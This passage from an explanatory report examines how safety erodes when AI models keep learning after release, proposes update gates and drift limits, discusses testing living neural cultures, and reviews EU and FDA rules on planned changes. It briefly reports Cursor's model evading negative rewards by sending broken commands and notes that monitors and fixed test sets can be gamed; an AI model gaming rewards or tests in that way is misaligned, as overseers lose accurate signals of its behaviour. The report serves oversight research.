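| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

None of this training was meant to be harmful. After the first three subjects, the unprotected model's average score on those subjects had risen from 38.2 to 62.7, so an operator who checked only its task performance would have seen an improvement. Elastic weight consolidation helped a little, giving a safety score of 52.1 at that point, compared with 43.6 without it.

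The direction of this result is more trustworthy than the size of the fall. Refusals make up only a third of the score, so losing all of them could lower it by 33 points at most. For the score to fall by 66.5 points, the truthfulness and bias scores must also have dropped a lot, which is surprising after training on exam questions and ordinary code. Guo and colleagues attribute the slower decline at the end to refusals getting close to their minimum, but this can't explain the results on the other two tests.

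SafeAnchor, their own method, protected the model much better. It uses 500 examples to find the directions in which changing the weights would most affect safety, then removes most of each update's movement along those directions. For example, if moving along the first of two axes affects safety and an update would move the weights by (3, 4), full removal leaves (0, 4). After training on each subject, the system also tests the model on 200 harmful requests and retrains it on safety examples if its refusal rate has dropped more than 5% below the original level.

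The protected model still lost about two points per subject, or nearly 10 in total. The check measures only refusals, so it would not catch a decline in truthfulness or an increase in bias.

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) used a more direct measure, the share of 240 harmful requests that a model carried out. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B to write code, summarise German text and answer science questions, one task after another, with 5,000 examples of each task and in all six possible orders. Harmful compliance ended higher than it started in every order, rising on average from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama.

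The order of the updates made a large difference. Training on science questions raised Llama's harmful compliance to only 10.4% when it came first, but the sequences that ended with it finished at an average of 47.7%. Some updates also repaired part of the earlier damage. In one sequence, Mistral's harmful compliance fell from 72.9% to 57.9% after it trained on code. Guo and colleagues found that order had almost no effect with their subjects and safety score. Because order can matter, developers can't assume that an update that is safe for the original model will be safe after several others.

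The training also made the models less likely to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. Llama refused 72.4% of these at the start and about 12% after the three tasks. Much of the safety loss may therefore have been a general shift towards doing whatever the user asks.

Replay reversed that shift but overcorrected. The researchers added 500 safety examples to each task. Of these, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless request with a helpful answer. Results for Mistral, averaged over three of the orders, were as follows:

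| Mistral-7B | Carried out harmful requests | Refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Before the three tasks | 52.1% | 13.0% |
| No protection | 69.6% | 3.9% |
| Replay | 1.0% | 66.4% |
| Distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% |

With replay, the model carried out almost none of the harmful requests, but it also refused two-thirds of the harmless ones. Distillation kept the model close to how it began, so Mistral still carried out almost half of the harmful requests. Scores on the three tasks were similar with every method, so anyone checking only those scores would have missed both problems.

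Inspecting the models' internals was not a reliable way to judge their safety. The internal pattern associated with refusal changed much more with replay than with distillation, even though replay produced far more refusals. A monitor that treated any change in this pattern as a sign of danger would have rated the less safe model as safer.

All the models in these two studies date from 2023 or 2024 and are much smaller than today's leading ones. A third model that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested, Gemma-2-9B, lost less of its safety behaviour, with harmful compliance rising from 2.1% to an average of 8.5%. The damage clearly varies between models, and newer ones might suffer less or more.

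### The update gate

Every weight update puts the earlier test results in doubt. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that losing these results matters more than the computing time for the update, since benchmark scores, safety reviews and outside approvals all refer to one specific model file. It proposes a way for a model to keep learning without changing the released file. But if the running model behaves differently, an unchanged file is not enough to show that the old tests still apply.

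An operator can deal with this by testing every update before releasing it. This procedure is an update gate.

1. Save a complete copy of the current version, including its settings and any stored notes.
2. Train a separate candidate and leave the current version in use.
3. Run a fixed set of tests on the candidate. They should cover its ordinary work, harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble them, and honesty.
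4. Compare the results with those of the current version, and reject the candidate if any important score has dropped by more than a set amount.
5. Release the candidate to a small share of users.
6. Monitor complaints, refusals, errors and unusual actions, and compare them with those of users who still have the old version.
7. Release it to everyone if the results are good. If they are not, restore the saved copy, which is called a rollback.

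Some companies already do parts of this. *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL*, an anonymous news summary, reports that Cursor runs a set of tests on each new checkpoint before release. With a five-hour cycle, people can't study every result in detail, so release decisions have to depend mostly on the tests and thresholds.

### Twenty small losses

The gate's most serious weakness is that each candidate can be slightly worse than the last. Suppose the original model scores 95 on a safety test, and the rule allows a candidate to score up to 0.5 points below the current version. The first update scores 94.5 and passes. The second scores 94.0 and also passes, because the comparison is now with 94.5. If every update loses the full 0.5 points, then after n updates the score is

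$$S_n = 95 - 0.5\,n, \qquad\text{so}\qquad S_{20} = 85$$

The model has lost 10 points without failing a check. With a new version every five hours, that loss would take 100 hours, or just over four days.

The remedy is to compare each candidate with both the original model and the current one. If the rule also forbids a total loss of more than two points, the first four updates pass and the fifth fails at 92.5. The operator may have a good reason to change the baseline, for example after rewriting the rules on what the model should refuse, but should do so openly, because moving the baseline after every update would bring the problem back.

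Small losses are also hard to measure. If a test has 1,000 questions and both versions answer about 95% of them safely, chance alone typically shifts the difference between their scores by about one point, assuming separate random samples of questions. This is twice the loss the rule allows. To detect a half-point loss with reasonable confidence, the operator needs about 15,000 questions for each version. A total loss of 10 points is easy to detect with 1,000 questions, which is another reason to compare with the original.

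Repeated attempts make this worse. A candidate that has really lost 1.5 points would have about a 16% chance of passing the 1,000-question test. If the team trains five such candidates and releases the first one that passes, it has about a 58% chance of releasing one of them.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) offers a better way to set the thresholds. Its researchers tested an unchanged model repeatedly to see how much its scores varied by chance. To find out how much change their tests could detect, they then created drift of known strength by fine-tuning models on medical advice, varying the harmful share from none to all. A single overall score would have missed the drift because only some kinds of behaviour had changed, so a gate needs a separate limit for each kind.

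### What else gets past the gate

A fixed set of tests covers only the failures that someone thought of. A team that tested only coding after the insecure-code training would have missed the praise for dictators. If developers keep adjusting the model until it passes, it may also improve on those particular questions but not on others. They can reduce this risk by regularly replacing some tests and keeping them secret from the people who train the model, while retaining enough old questions to measure long-term change.

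Releasing to a few users first will usually miss rare failures. If a candidate does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations, the first 10,000 have about a 90% chance of containing no example. The signals that operators monitor can also be misleading. Cursor's model avoided negative rewards by sending broken commands, so a team that watched only the reward would have thought the model was improving.

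Notes can change a model's behaviour without passing through the gate. The model in Pokémon Red went wrong because of a sentence stored in its notes, and testing its weights without those notes would not have revealed the problem. Operators who let a model keep notes need to test it with realistic ones and save its notes along with the weights.

The gate also depends on there being one current version. If a model learned separately from each of a million users, the operator would have a million versions to test, each with its own history of updates. Testing a sample would reveal common problems but could miss a model that one user had deliberately trained to misbehave.

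A rollback restores a model's earlier weights, but it can't undo harmful answers the model has already given or actions an agent has already taken. It also discards anything useful the model has learned since the saved copy. If the operator leaves the training data and rewards unchanged, the next version may well develop the same fault.

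## Testing and monitoring a living network that cannot be copied

An update gate for software needs a saved copy of the current version and a separate candidate to test. A culture offers neither, because nobody can copy it and it keeps changing during the test. Testers can still gather useful evidence by studying groups of cultures and repeating checks over weeks. They can also limit what the equipment around the tissue can do.

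### What ordinary testing takes for granted

A developer can give several teams of testers the same model, but living cultures differ even when a laboratory prepares them in the same way. Kim and colleagues recorded more than 500 identically prepared cultures and sorted them by their spontaneous activity. About 44% burst roughly once a second, and 32% roughly once every ten seconds. Another 17% fired in narrow, regular bursts with little activity in between, and the remaining 7% had no common rhythm. Some types were much better than others at recognising light flashes. A good result from one culture is therefore weak evidence of how another from the same batch will perform.

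Software testers can also repeat a run. If they fix a model's random choices, the same prompt gives almost exactly the same answer, so they can change one word at a time to find out what caused a failure. A culture's response varies between runs and can change a great deal over days. *From Neural Activity to Computation* (2025) describes an experiment in which three cultures received the digits 0 to 9 as patterns of pulses, arranged like the segments of a digital clock. A readout that the researchers trained and tested on the same day recognised 74% of the digits on the first day, 72% on the second and 69% on the third. The first day's readout, reused without retraining, scored 46% on the second day and 37% on the third. Guessing would score 10%.

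The cultures' responses still contained information about the digits, but in a form the old readout could no longer use. A culture could therefore pass a test one day and fail the same test the next, even though nobody had tried to train it. The test pulses may have contributed to the change, since each session delivered 200 patterns.

Routine care can also affect a culture's activity. In *Information encoding and decoding in in-vitro neural networks on micro electrode arrays* (2024), activity rose and fell with the schedule on which researchers changed the fluid that feeds the cells. Testers who always worked on the day after a change could miss how a culture behaves on other days.

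A software team can reload a saved model after a bad test. Laboratories can store neurons but not the network they form, so they cannot save what a culture has learned. Zhou and colleagues keep young neurons in liquid nitrogen and thaw a vial when they need a new culture. The thawed cells then have to grow new connections on the chip and mature for another 60 days.

Testers also can't inspect the connections in a living network. With a large model, they can compare two files of weights to confirm that the model in use is the one they tested, even though researchers can't interpret most of the weights. Recordings of activity are a poor substitute. *Adaptive Network Stabilization Despite Profound Structural Reorganization in Human Organotypic Cultures* followed slices of human brain tissue for about three weeks. Bursts of activity across the network did not change significantly, even though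 the tissue had lost many neurons. Finer measures, such as how regularly single cells fired, shifted between days 7 and 15 and then moved back towards their starting values. Brain slices differ from cultures, but testers who watched only one overall measure could miss similar changes in a dish.

### When the test changes the tissue

Training and testing living tissue both consist of sending pulses and recording what happens, whereas with a frozen model they are separate operations. According to a summary by Wagenaar and colleagues, when Shahaf and Marom trained cultures by stopping a stimulus after a success, the same pulses served for both training and testing.

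A little testing may be enough to change an organoid. In *Stimulus-Evoked Network Dynamics in Human Cortical Organoids*, Nadimi, Gogineni and colleagues (2026) gave two human organoids ten pulses, 30 seconds apart, on each of days 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7. A third organoid of the same age received no pulses until day 7. On day 7, the third organoid responded at 93% of the 4,096 electrodes, while the other two responded at 9% and 12%. The paper reports five earlier sessions for these two, but its schedule shows only four before day 7, or about 40 pulses.

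The organoids' response to the first pulse on day 7 was still strong. In one organoid it was about 37,000 spikes, compared with 50,000 on day 1, but the average over all ten pulses had fallen from about 32,000 to 8,500. A tester who sent only one pulse would have judged that organoid fairly healthy and missed how quickly it tired. This tiring helps explain why the count of responding electrodes fell so far, since the count includes only electrodes that responded reliably throughout the session.

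The comparison depends on a single control organoid, and organoids vary a lot. The decline wasn't steady either, because both other organoids had responded at nearly every electrode on day 4. Each pulse went through 26 or 29 electrodes at once and set off a burst across the network, so gentler tests might affect the organoids less. Nadimi and colleagues haven't yet tested whether the organoids recover after a longer rest. Even so, testers shouldn't assume a short test is harmless.

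### What 312 sessions without a failure would show

The numbers in this example are an illustration, not results from an experiment. Suppose a culture steers a robot, and a failure is any session in which the robot enters a forbidden area. Testers run 312 sessions and see no failures. If the sessions are independent and each has a probability p of failure, the chance of seeing no failures in n sessions is (1 − p) to the power n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

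$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n} = \frac{3}{312} \approx 1\%$$

Even if the robot failed in one session in 100 on average, the testers would still have a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

Now suppose the sessions come from 26 cultures, with 12 sessions each. A culture that behaves well in one session will probably behave well in the next, so its later sessions add less information. The correlation ρ measures this similarity. It is 0 if two sessions from one culture are no more alike than two from different cultures, and 1 if all the sessions from one culture turn out the same way. With m sessions per culture, the effective number of sessions is

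$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho} = \frac{312}{1+11\times 0.5} = 48$$

if ρ is 0.5. The upper bound is now 3/48, or about 6%.

More sessions with the same 26 cultures would hardly help, because with this correlation even an unlimited number would raise the effective sample only to 26/0.5, or 52. To return the bound to 1% with 12 sessions per culture, the testers would need about 163 cultures. For comparison, Chip.pl's *Żywe neurony zamiast czystego krzemu. Pierwsze poza Australią biologiczne centrum danych* (2026) reports that Cortical Labs' cluster in Melbourne has 120 CL1 machines.

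The value of 0.5 is an assumption, and the 312 sessions can't confirm it because they all had the same outcome, which leaves no variation to analyse. A graded measure, such as how close the robot came to the forbidden area, would let the testers estimate how similar the sessions from one culture are.

Even the 6% applies only to cultures in the states that the testers sampled. Age alone can take a culture out of those states. *Understanding the temporal evolution of neuronal connectivity in cultured networks* found that rat cultures had few significant connections for about five days, after which the number grew rapidly for 10 to 15 days and then levelled off. In some batches, it had begun to fall by day 35. Feeding, rest and new training can also change a culture's state.

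Suppose a culture spends 80% of its working time in states like those in the test and 20% in others, such as the hour after intensive training. The testers know nothing about the failure rate in the other states, so in the worst case it is 100%. The upper bound on the overall rate is then

$$0.8\times 6\% + 0.2\times 100\% \approx 25\%$$

The true rate may be far lower, but the 312 sessions can't show that. The testers would have to run sessions in the untested states or stop using the culture when it enters one of them.

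### A protocol for tissue

A workable protocol would combine tests of many cultures with continued checks on each one in use, because testers can't certify a culture once and rely on the result for months.

1. Record every culture for a control period before training, and reject those that are too quiet or too unstable.
2. Run the same task without cells, with recorded spikes in place of live ones, and with the decoder's outputs assigned to the wrong actions.
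3. Choose all settings and pass marks on one group of cultures, then test them on a held-out group that played no part in those choices.
4. Repeat a short reference task at fixed intervals, with the same inputs, the same decoder and the same time since feeding.
5. Give a comparison group the same care, but run the reference task on it only at the beginning and end.
6. Test again after an hour, a day and a week of rest, and after training on something new.
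7. Set limits on drift in advance, and withdraw any culture that crosses them.
8. Treat a culture that has had further training as a new system, and repeat the safety tests.

*In Vitro Studies of Neuronal Networks and Synaptic Plasticity* describes a procedure by Chiappalone and coworkers for screening cultures before testing. The procedure accepts a culture only if its firing rate is high enough and stays stable, and it excludes electrodes that can't produce a widespread response. Screening makes the test results more consistent, but they describe only the cultures that passed.

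Testers should look at each wrong assignment of the decoder's outputs separately. In the navigation experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the average over five wrong assignments didn't improve, but the match rate for one of them rose from 33% to 41% in the best group. That assignment swapped left and right but left "forward" in place, so about two-thirds of the measured rate of improvement didn't depend on telling left from right.

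The comparison group in step 5 is a larger version of the control used by Nadimi and colleagues. If the frequently tested cultures behave differently from the others, the reference task has probably changed them. The testers could then shorten the task or run it less often, although drift would go unnoticed for longer.

Tests after new training have to specify what happened to the software. Yeni Akit's *Bilim insanları peşine düştü... İnsanların yerini yapay zeka alacak! Beyin hücreleri* describes unpublished work at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, where researchers trained a CL1 to play Mario Kart. They say it remembered the game after training on other tasks. If true, this would be the closest a culture has come to accumulating skills. But the laboratory works with reservoir computing, in which a trained readout can hold the skill. If the team reconnected the readout it had saved for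 Mario Kart, the result would show that the culture's responses had stayed consistent, not that the tissue had stored two skills.

The drift limits should allow for ordinary variation. Suppose a culture averages 80% on the reference task during the control period, with a standard deviation of 4 points between runs. If the variation follows a bell curve, an unchanged culture has about a 50% chance of falling below 72%, two standard deviations below the average, at least once in 30 checks. For 68%, three standard deviations below, the chance is about 4%. The testers could treat 72% as a warning and withdraw the culture at 68%. As with software updates, they should measure drift from the original average, not from the previous check. A large, sudden rise should also trigger a review, since it too means the culture has changed.

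### Pooling cultures

Cortical Labs has recently tried to make its systems more reliable by combining cultures. New Atlas' *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI* describes HIVE, which links 15 CL1 machines. In a symbol-recognition test, combining seven machines raised accuracy from around 80% to 99%. In a navigation task, the best single machine got 40% of the maximum score, and several machines choosing moves together got about 70%. These are preliminary results from the company.

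Majority voting can produce the gain in accuracy without a "hive mind". If seven cultures each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote would be right about 97% of the time. With more than two possible answers, wrong votes tend to be split among them, so the group can do even better.

Pooling helps when cultures' performance varies from day to day, but it can also hide a failing culture. If one of the seven drifted until it performed at chance, the majority would still be right about 94% of the time, a drop of less than three points that an operator watching only the combined score could easily miss. Each culture therefore needs its own reference task and its own limits. The machines may also fail together, for example if they all receive the same bad batch of fluid, and then the calculation no longer applies because it assumes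 independent mistakes.

### Limits outside the tissue

Engineers can't set the strength of a chosen synapse, but they fully control the software and machinery that turn spikes into actions. *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells* (Nield, 2026) covers a recent demonstration by Cortical Labs. According to CNews, a Russian technology site, the team directed the robot to a target on a simple map.

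The decoder is the natural place for the first limit. If its only commands are to walk forward, turn left and turn right, the robot can't run or jump, whatever the neurons learn. Keeping the decoder fixed also makes changes in behaviour easier to trace to the tissue. But it can't guarantee safety, because a series of permitted movements could still take the robot down a staircase. A separate program that doesn't use the neurons' signals should therefore limit the robot's speed and stop it at a boundary.

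The digit experiment showed that a fixed decoder can stop working within a day. As a compromise, Zhou and colleagues kept their decoder's rules fixed but remeasured the usual activity in each output area before each episode, using the previous 60 steps. This corrects for a general rise or fall in activity, but it can also hide that change from anyone who watches only the moves. The operator should log these measurements and set limits on them too. Retraining the readout instead is a software update and should go through an update gate.

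A full log would record every pulse, spike and action, along with feeding times, temperature and software versions. The raw electrical signal is harder to keep. The array in the digit experiment took 20,000 readings a second from each of 4,096 electrodes, which is about 14 terabytes a day at two bytes per reading. Most operators would therefore keep only the spikes and short samples of the raw signal. After an accident, investigators could run the recorded spikes through the decoder again to check whether the software had worked correctly, but they couldn't rerun the culture to see what it would have done with a different input.

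Operators need to keep a log for each culture as well as for each customer. Cortical Labs lets outside users run their own code on living neurons through its cloud service. If two customers used the same culture in turn, the second would get tissue that the first had already stimulated, and would need to know that history to interpret the results. Zhou and colleagues couldn't rule out effects of earlier stimulation even between trials in a single experiment.

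The last limit is a switch that disconnects the tissue from everything it controls. It should work independently of the main software and leave the machinery in a safe state, such as standing still. Disconnection stops further actions at once, but the culture keeps changing while disconnected, so the operator should repeat the reference task before reconnecting it. Since nobody can copy a culture, disconnecting it leaves no working copy elsewhere, which is an advantage over AI models, whose stolen weights can run on any suitable computer.

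### Knowledge transplant

In April 2026 Kim and colleagues described a procedure they call knowledge transplant, in which they move the software readout from one culture to another and adjust it to suit the new culture. Despite the name, the procedure does not transfer what the first culture has learned, so it does not provide a backup of that learning.

The procedure starts with an "expert", a culture whose readout the researchers have trained on thousands of inputs. They choose another culture with the same type of spontaneous activity, the "student", and send it a few of the same inputs. Software compares how activity in the two cultures develops after each input and finds a geometric transformation that lines up the student's responses with the expert's. It then uses this transformation to convert the expert's readout into one for the student.

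Suppose, in a simplified case with one electrode, that the expert produces 40 spikes in response to one pattern and 20 in response to another, and its readout separates them at 30. The student produces 20 and 10. Its counts are half as large, so the converted readout separates them at 15. The real procedure does something similar with recordings from 128 electrodes, which can work because the readout is only a weighted sum.

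The researchers compared transplanted readouts with readouts trained from scratch, using the same data from each student. The transplanted readouts kept improving as more data arrived. Training from scratch was less reliable. In one of the two examples shown, its accuracy fell after about 15 minutes because the culture's activity had shifted. Within about ten minutes, the transplanted readouts had passed the best accuracy that training from scratch ever reached, and after an hour they were about 20% above it. If that best accuracy were 70%, for example, theirs would be about 84%. Kim and colleagues report that transplanting cut learning time by 80%.

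This result is useful to anyone who has to replace cultures every few weeks. The comparison favours the transplant in one respect, because the expert had already gone through a long training session and came from a group of top performers. The method also depends on finding a good match, and the researchers demonstrated it only with two of their four types, which together made up 61% of the samples. Testing transplants from badly matched or untrained experts would show how much of the benefit comes from the expert's experience.

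Whether a transplant counts as a backup depends on where the learning took place. In this system the researchers trained only the readout, which they can save and use with another culture, so the transplant is a partial backup of the system's function. If a culture had learned Pong through changes in its synapses, the procedure would not transfer those changes. They would be lost when the culture died, as in mortal computation.

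The transplant from an expert culture to a student culture can't serve as a backup for safety testing. The alignment uses responses to ten patterns of light, and two cultures that agree on those may respond differently to an eleventh, so test results from the expert don't carry over to the student. The procedure also can't return a culture to an earlier state, so investigators can't use it to reproduce a failure. If the expert's readout contains a mistake, the transplant may pass it on.

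### How large is the risk today?

Nothing cultures have done so far is dangerous in itself. They have recognised simple symbols and steered through simple maps, which ordinary software can do on a cheap computer. The field is also small. Chip.pl reports that the installation in Singapore has 20 machines, each able to keep a culture alive for up to six months. Yeni Akit reports that about 40 people and organisations own a CL1 or pay for remote access, and 4,000 more are on a waiting list. Both figures come from Cortical Labs.

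Some news reports make the technology seem more capable than the evidence supports. CNews says that CL1 machines with 16 million neurons learned in two days to recognise speech and identify the speaker, but it cites no study. The description resembles the 2023 Brainoware experiment, which used an organoid and a trained readout to distinguish speakers.

The software around the tissue may be a greater risk than the tissue. According to Chip.pl, silicon produced the graphics and ran the game in the Doom demonstration, while neurons processed the sensory data and chose the moves. This account leaves out the trained encoder, which may have learned to play the game through the neurons. Future systems could have even more capable software. *A primer on in vitro biological neural networks* argues that the field will need new machine-learning methods to interpret the activity of cultures and learn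 to control it.

Suppose a company connects a culture to a language model that can browse the internet and operate laboratory equipment. Nearly all the dangerous abilities would come from the language model, so testers should examine it first. They could then repeat the tests with recorded spikes in place of the culture's live ones. Any harmful ability that remained would not depend on the living tissue. If one disappeared, the tissue would deserve closer study, though the testers would have to check that the recording hadn't just broken the system.

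There are good reasons to prepare now. Operators can start keeping records with little effort while there are at most a few hundred machines, and they can't reconstruct a culture's history after it dies. Cultures already control a physical robot, and remote access lets people without a laboratory experiment on them. Developers also need much of the same information for their own work. Johnson Zhou of Cortical Labs said part of the challenge is understanding which approaches give stable results, according to CNews.

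The case for waiting is also strong. The organoids that learned to balance a pole lost the skill within 45 minutes, so they had little chance to build up dangerous abilities over weeks of use. Any detailed safety threshold would be a guess, and it might suit flat cultures with about 60 electrodes but not the systems that replace them. Setting one would also take experts' time away from software models that can already cause harm. Tissue is unlikely to become dangerous suddenly, because a new culture takes months to grow and mature, and a company that produced an exceptionally capable one couldn't quickly make many copies of it.

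These arguments conflict less than they seem to. Control groups, reference tasks and complete logs are worth having now, because researchers need them to find out whether the tissue learns at all. Safety tests for dangerous abilities can wait until there are abilities to test. It would be time to reconsider if a culture kept a useful skill for days without practice, if replacing the culture with simple software made a capable system clearly worse, or if the culture controlled equipment that could injure someone. The last could happen well before the others, because a culture that isn't intelligent could still be connected to a heavy machine and steer it badly.

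## Rules for systems that change after release and for computing with living tissue

In both the EU and the US, a company can change a product after approval if it described and assessed the change in advance, while other important changes need a new assessment. This works well for software, because the developer can test each update before releasing it, but badly for living tissue, because nobody can list in advance the changes a culture will go through. Separate rules for human cells deal mainly with where the cells came from and what researchers do with them.

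### Changes under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs. The definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, adds that a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", meaning its behaviour can change through learning while people use it. The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so the Act covers both frozen models and models that keep learning.

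Most of the strict duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI for hiring, education and law enforcement, and AI in products such as medical devices that already need an outside safety assessment. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Before marketing the system, the provider must show that it meets requirements for accuracy, risk management and human oversight, among others. This check is called a conformity assessment. For most of the listed uses, including hiring, the provider does the assessment itself, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*.

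A later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the initial assessment, and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment. Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

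CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a European think tank, concludes that learning from users can fall under this exception, but only within the limits of the original risk assessment. The provider decides how widely to draw those limits, and wide ones leave room for more updates. CERRE gives the example of a retailer that regularly retrains its hiring software on the latest twelve months of applications. The software's purpose stays the same, but its accuracy may shift between demographic groups, and it is hard to say when such a shift becomes a substantial modification. CERRE suggests that regulators publish worked examples and, where feasible, numerical thresholds. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the companies that gave support or input to the series.)

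Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become part of what it learns from later, or to reduce that risk as far as possible. For example, suppose hiring software favours men, so the company hires mostly men. If the software then learns from the records of successful employees, those records will be mostly male too.

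Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after release. The European Commission's *Recital 155* explains that this helps them deal sooner with risks from systems that continue to learn. The monitoring should also cover interactions with other AI systems where relevant.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus also lets the European Commission limit some of the Act's requirements for products whose own safety laws protect people equally well, so medical software may face fewer of them.

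### The FDA's change control plan

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including diagnostic software. A manufacturer usually needs new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, the manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again.

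The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a change control plan into a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. The description lists each planned change, how often it will happen, whether software or people will make it, and whether every copy of the device will change the same way. The protocol covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how users will be told. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests control the risks. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025.

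The FDA recommends that a plan contain a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It will consider plans in which the software updates itself, and suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for those updates. If a manufacturer departs from its authorised plan, the device generally becomes legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seize it.

An early example is Caption Guidance, which helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, and the manufacturer used a change control plan to cover future modifications.

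One of the FDA's hypothetical examples also addresses a weakness of update gates, which can let through a long series of small losses. A manufacturer wants to retrain a patient monitor to give fewer false alarms. The plan lets the monitor's sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) fall by only a fixed margin below the original device's, so losses from successive updates can't add up to more than that margin.

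### A diagnostic model that updates every week

Suppose a program looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays and retrains itself every week. When the manufacturer first applied for approval, the program detected 90% of cases. The plan allows retraining on new X-rays of the same kind, as long as the program still detects at least 88% of cases. It also allows adding X-ray machines that meet a stated specification. The European documentation describes the same changes.

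| Change | US, under the FDA's approach | EU, under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly retraining that passes every test | No new application | No new assessment |
| A new X-ray machine that meets the specification | No new application | No new assessment |
| Retraining that lowers sensitivity to 86% | The manufacturer can't release it under the plan | Outside the planned limits, so release would probably need a new assessment |
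| Testing with a different method of confirming pneumonia | Probably a new application | Depends on whether the change affects compliance |
| Detecting collapsed lungs as well | New application | New assessment, because the intended purpose has changed |
| A version for patients to use without a doctor | New application | New assessment, for the same reason |

In a similar example from the FDA, a manufacturer improves its ventilator software but can't use the planned method for establishing the right answers when testing it. The manufacturer probably needs a new application even though the plan included the improvement, because the FDA had approved the testing method along with the change.

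Proving that an update passes can be harder than making it. Suppose the manufacturer wants a program whose true sensitivity is 90% to have an 80% chance of passing, and one whose true sensitivity has fallen to 88% to have only a 5% chance. The number of confirmed pneumonia cases it needs is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.645+0.84)^2\times 0.9\times 0.1}{0.02^2}\approx 1{,}400$$

The numbers 1.645 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. If one X-ray in ten shows pneumonia, the manufacturer needs about 14,000 X-rays. Few manufacturers could collect that many new X-rays with confirmed diagnoses every week. They could reuse the same test images, but would then tend to choose versions that happen to do well on those images. Weekly updates may be legal, but monthly or quarterly ones would be easier to justify with good evidence.

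An approved update to one program can also cause problems in others that use its output. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery, a second uses that estimate to recommend anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to set the threshold for ward alarms. The first program's manufacturer retrains it on data from more recent patients under an approved plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. But its scores now mean something slightly different, and the other two programs haven't been adjusted to match. The ward alarm could get worse even though nobody changed it. Each manufacturer may have followed its own plan, and it isn't clear who should have tested the programs together.

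### Does the AI Act cover a dish of neurons?

The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system probably covers computing systems made with living tissue. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) interpret "machine-based" to include biological or organic systems "so long as they provide computational capacity". The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

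People could disagree about whether living tissue meets the condition about computational capacity. In the Braille experiment, an ordinary classifier did about as well without the organoids as with three of them, so a sceptic could say that the tissue contributed no useful computation. This disagreement may not matter much in practice, because the software around a culture often learns from examples or rewards, and the guidelines count both as AI techniques. Regulators could therefore apply the Act to the whole system without deciding whether the neurons had learned anything.

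It is harder to say which changes in a culture would count as a substantial modification. The definition refers to "a change to an AI system" and doesn't specify that a person has to make it. Drift could therefore qualify, and a culture might then need a new assessment after only a couple of days. But CERRE discusses modifications as changes that a provider or another company makes, and regulators may read the definition that way too.

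A provider might try to use the exception for changes planned in advance. The provider couldn't predict which synapses would change, but it could specify a range of performance. For example, it could promise to withdraw any culture that falls below a set score on a daily reference task. This would give regulators something to check, but a culture could stay within the range on that task while its behaviour changed in situations nobody had tested.

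Such a plan would fit the FDA's recommendations even less well. They apply to software that uses an AI model, so they could cover a culture's encoder and decoder but not the neurons. The law behind the recommendations allows plans for other kinds of device. But the FDA also wants manufacturers to consider how to return a device to an earlier version, which nobody can do with a culture.

The Act places few duties on a system merely for being an AI system. A culture that plays Pong isn't high-risk, and the Act largely exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market. Even a culture that steers a heavy robot might fall outside the high-risk rules. Under the Omnibus, a component has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The maker could argue that the culture is meant to move the robot, not to prevent accidents. The original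 definition also included components whose failure endangers people, so the outcome depends on how regulators apply the amended wording. Machinery law would still cover the robot.

### What a compute threshold measures

Some rules use the amount of calculation used to train a model as a rough sign of its capability. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model could pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Article 3 defines these as mathematical operations on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. Cultured neurons don't perform these operations, so their learning adds nothing to the total.

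The software around the tissue would add very little. If it used a billion operations per step and took ten steps a second, a year of non-stop training would use about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly one 30-millionth of the threshold. This doesn't matter today, because cultures can do so little, but the total would still be close to zero if they became much more capable.

A self-updating software model has a similar problem. Training takes about six operations for each weight and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. If a model with 7 billion weights learned from a billion tokens, the update would take

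$$6\times(7\times10^{9})\times10^{9}\approx 4\times10^{19}$$

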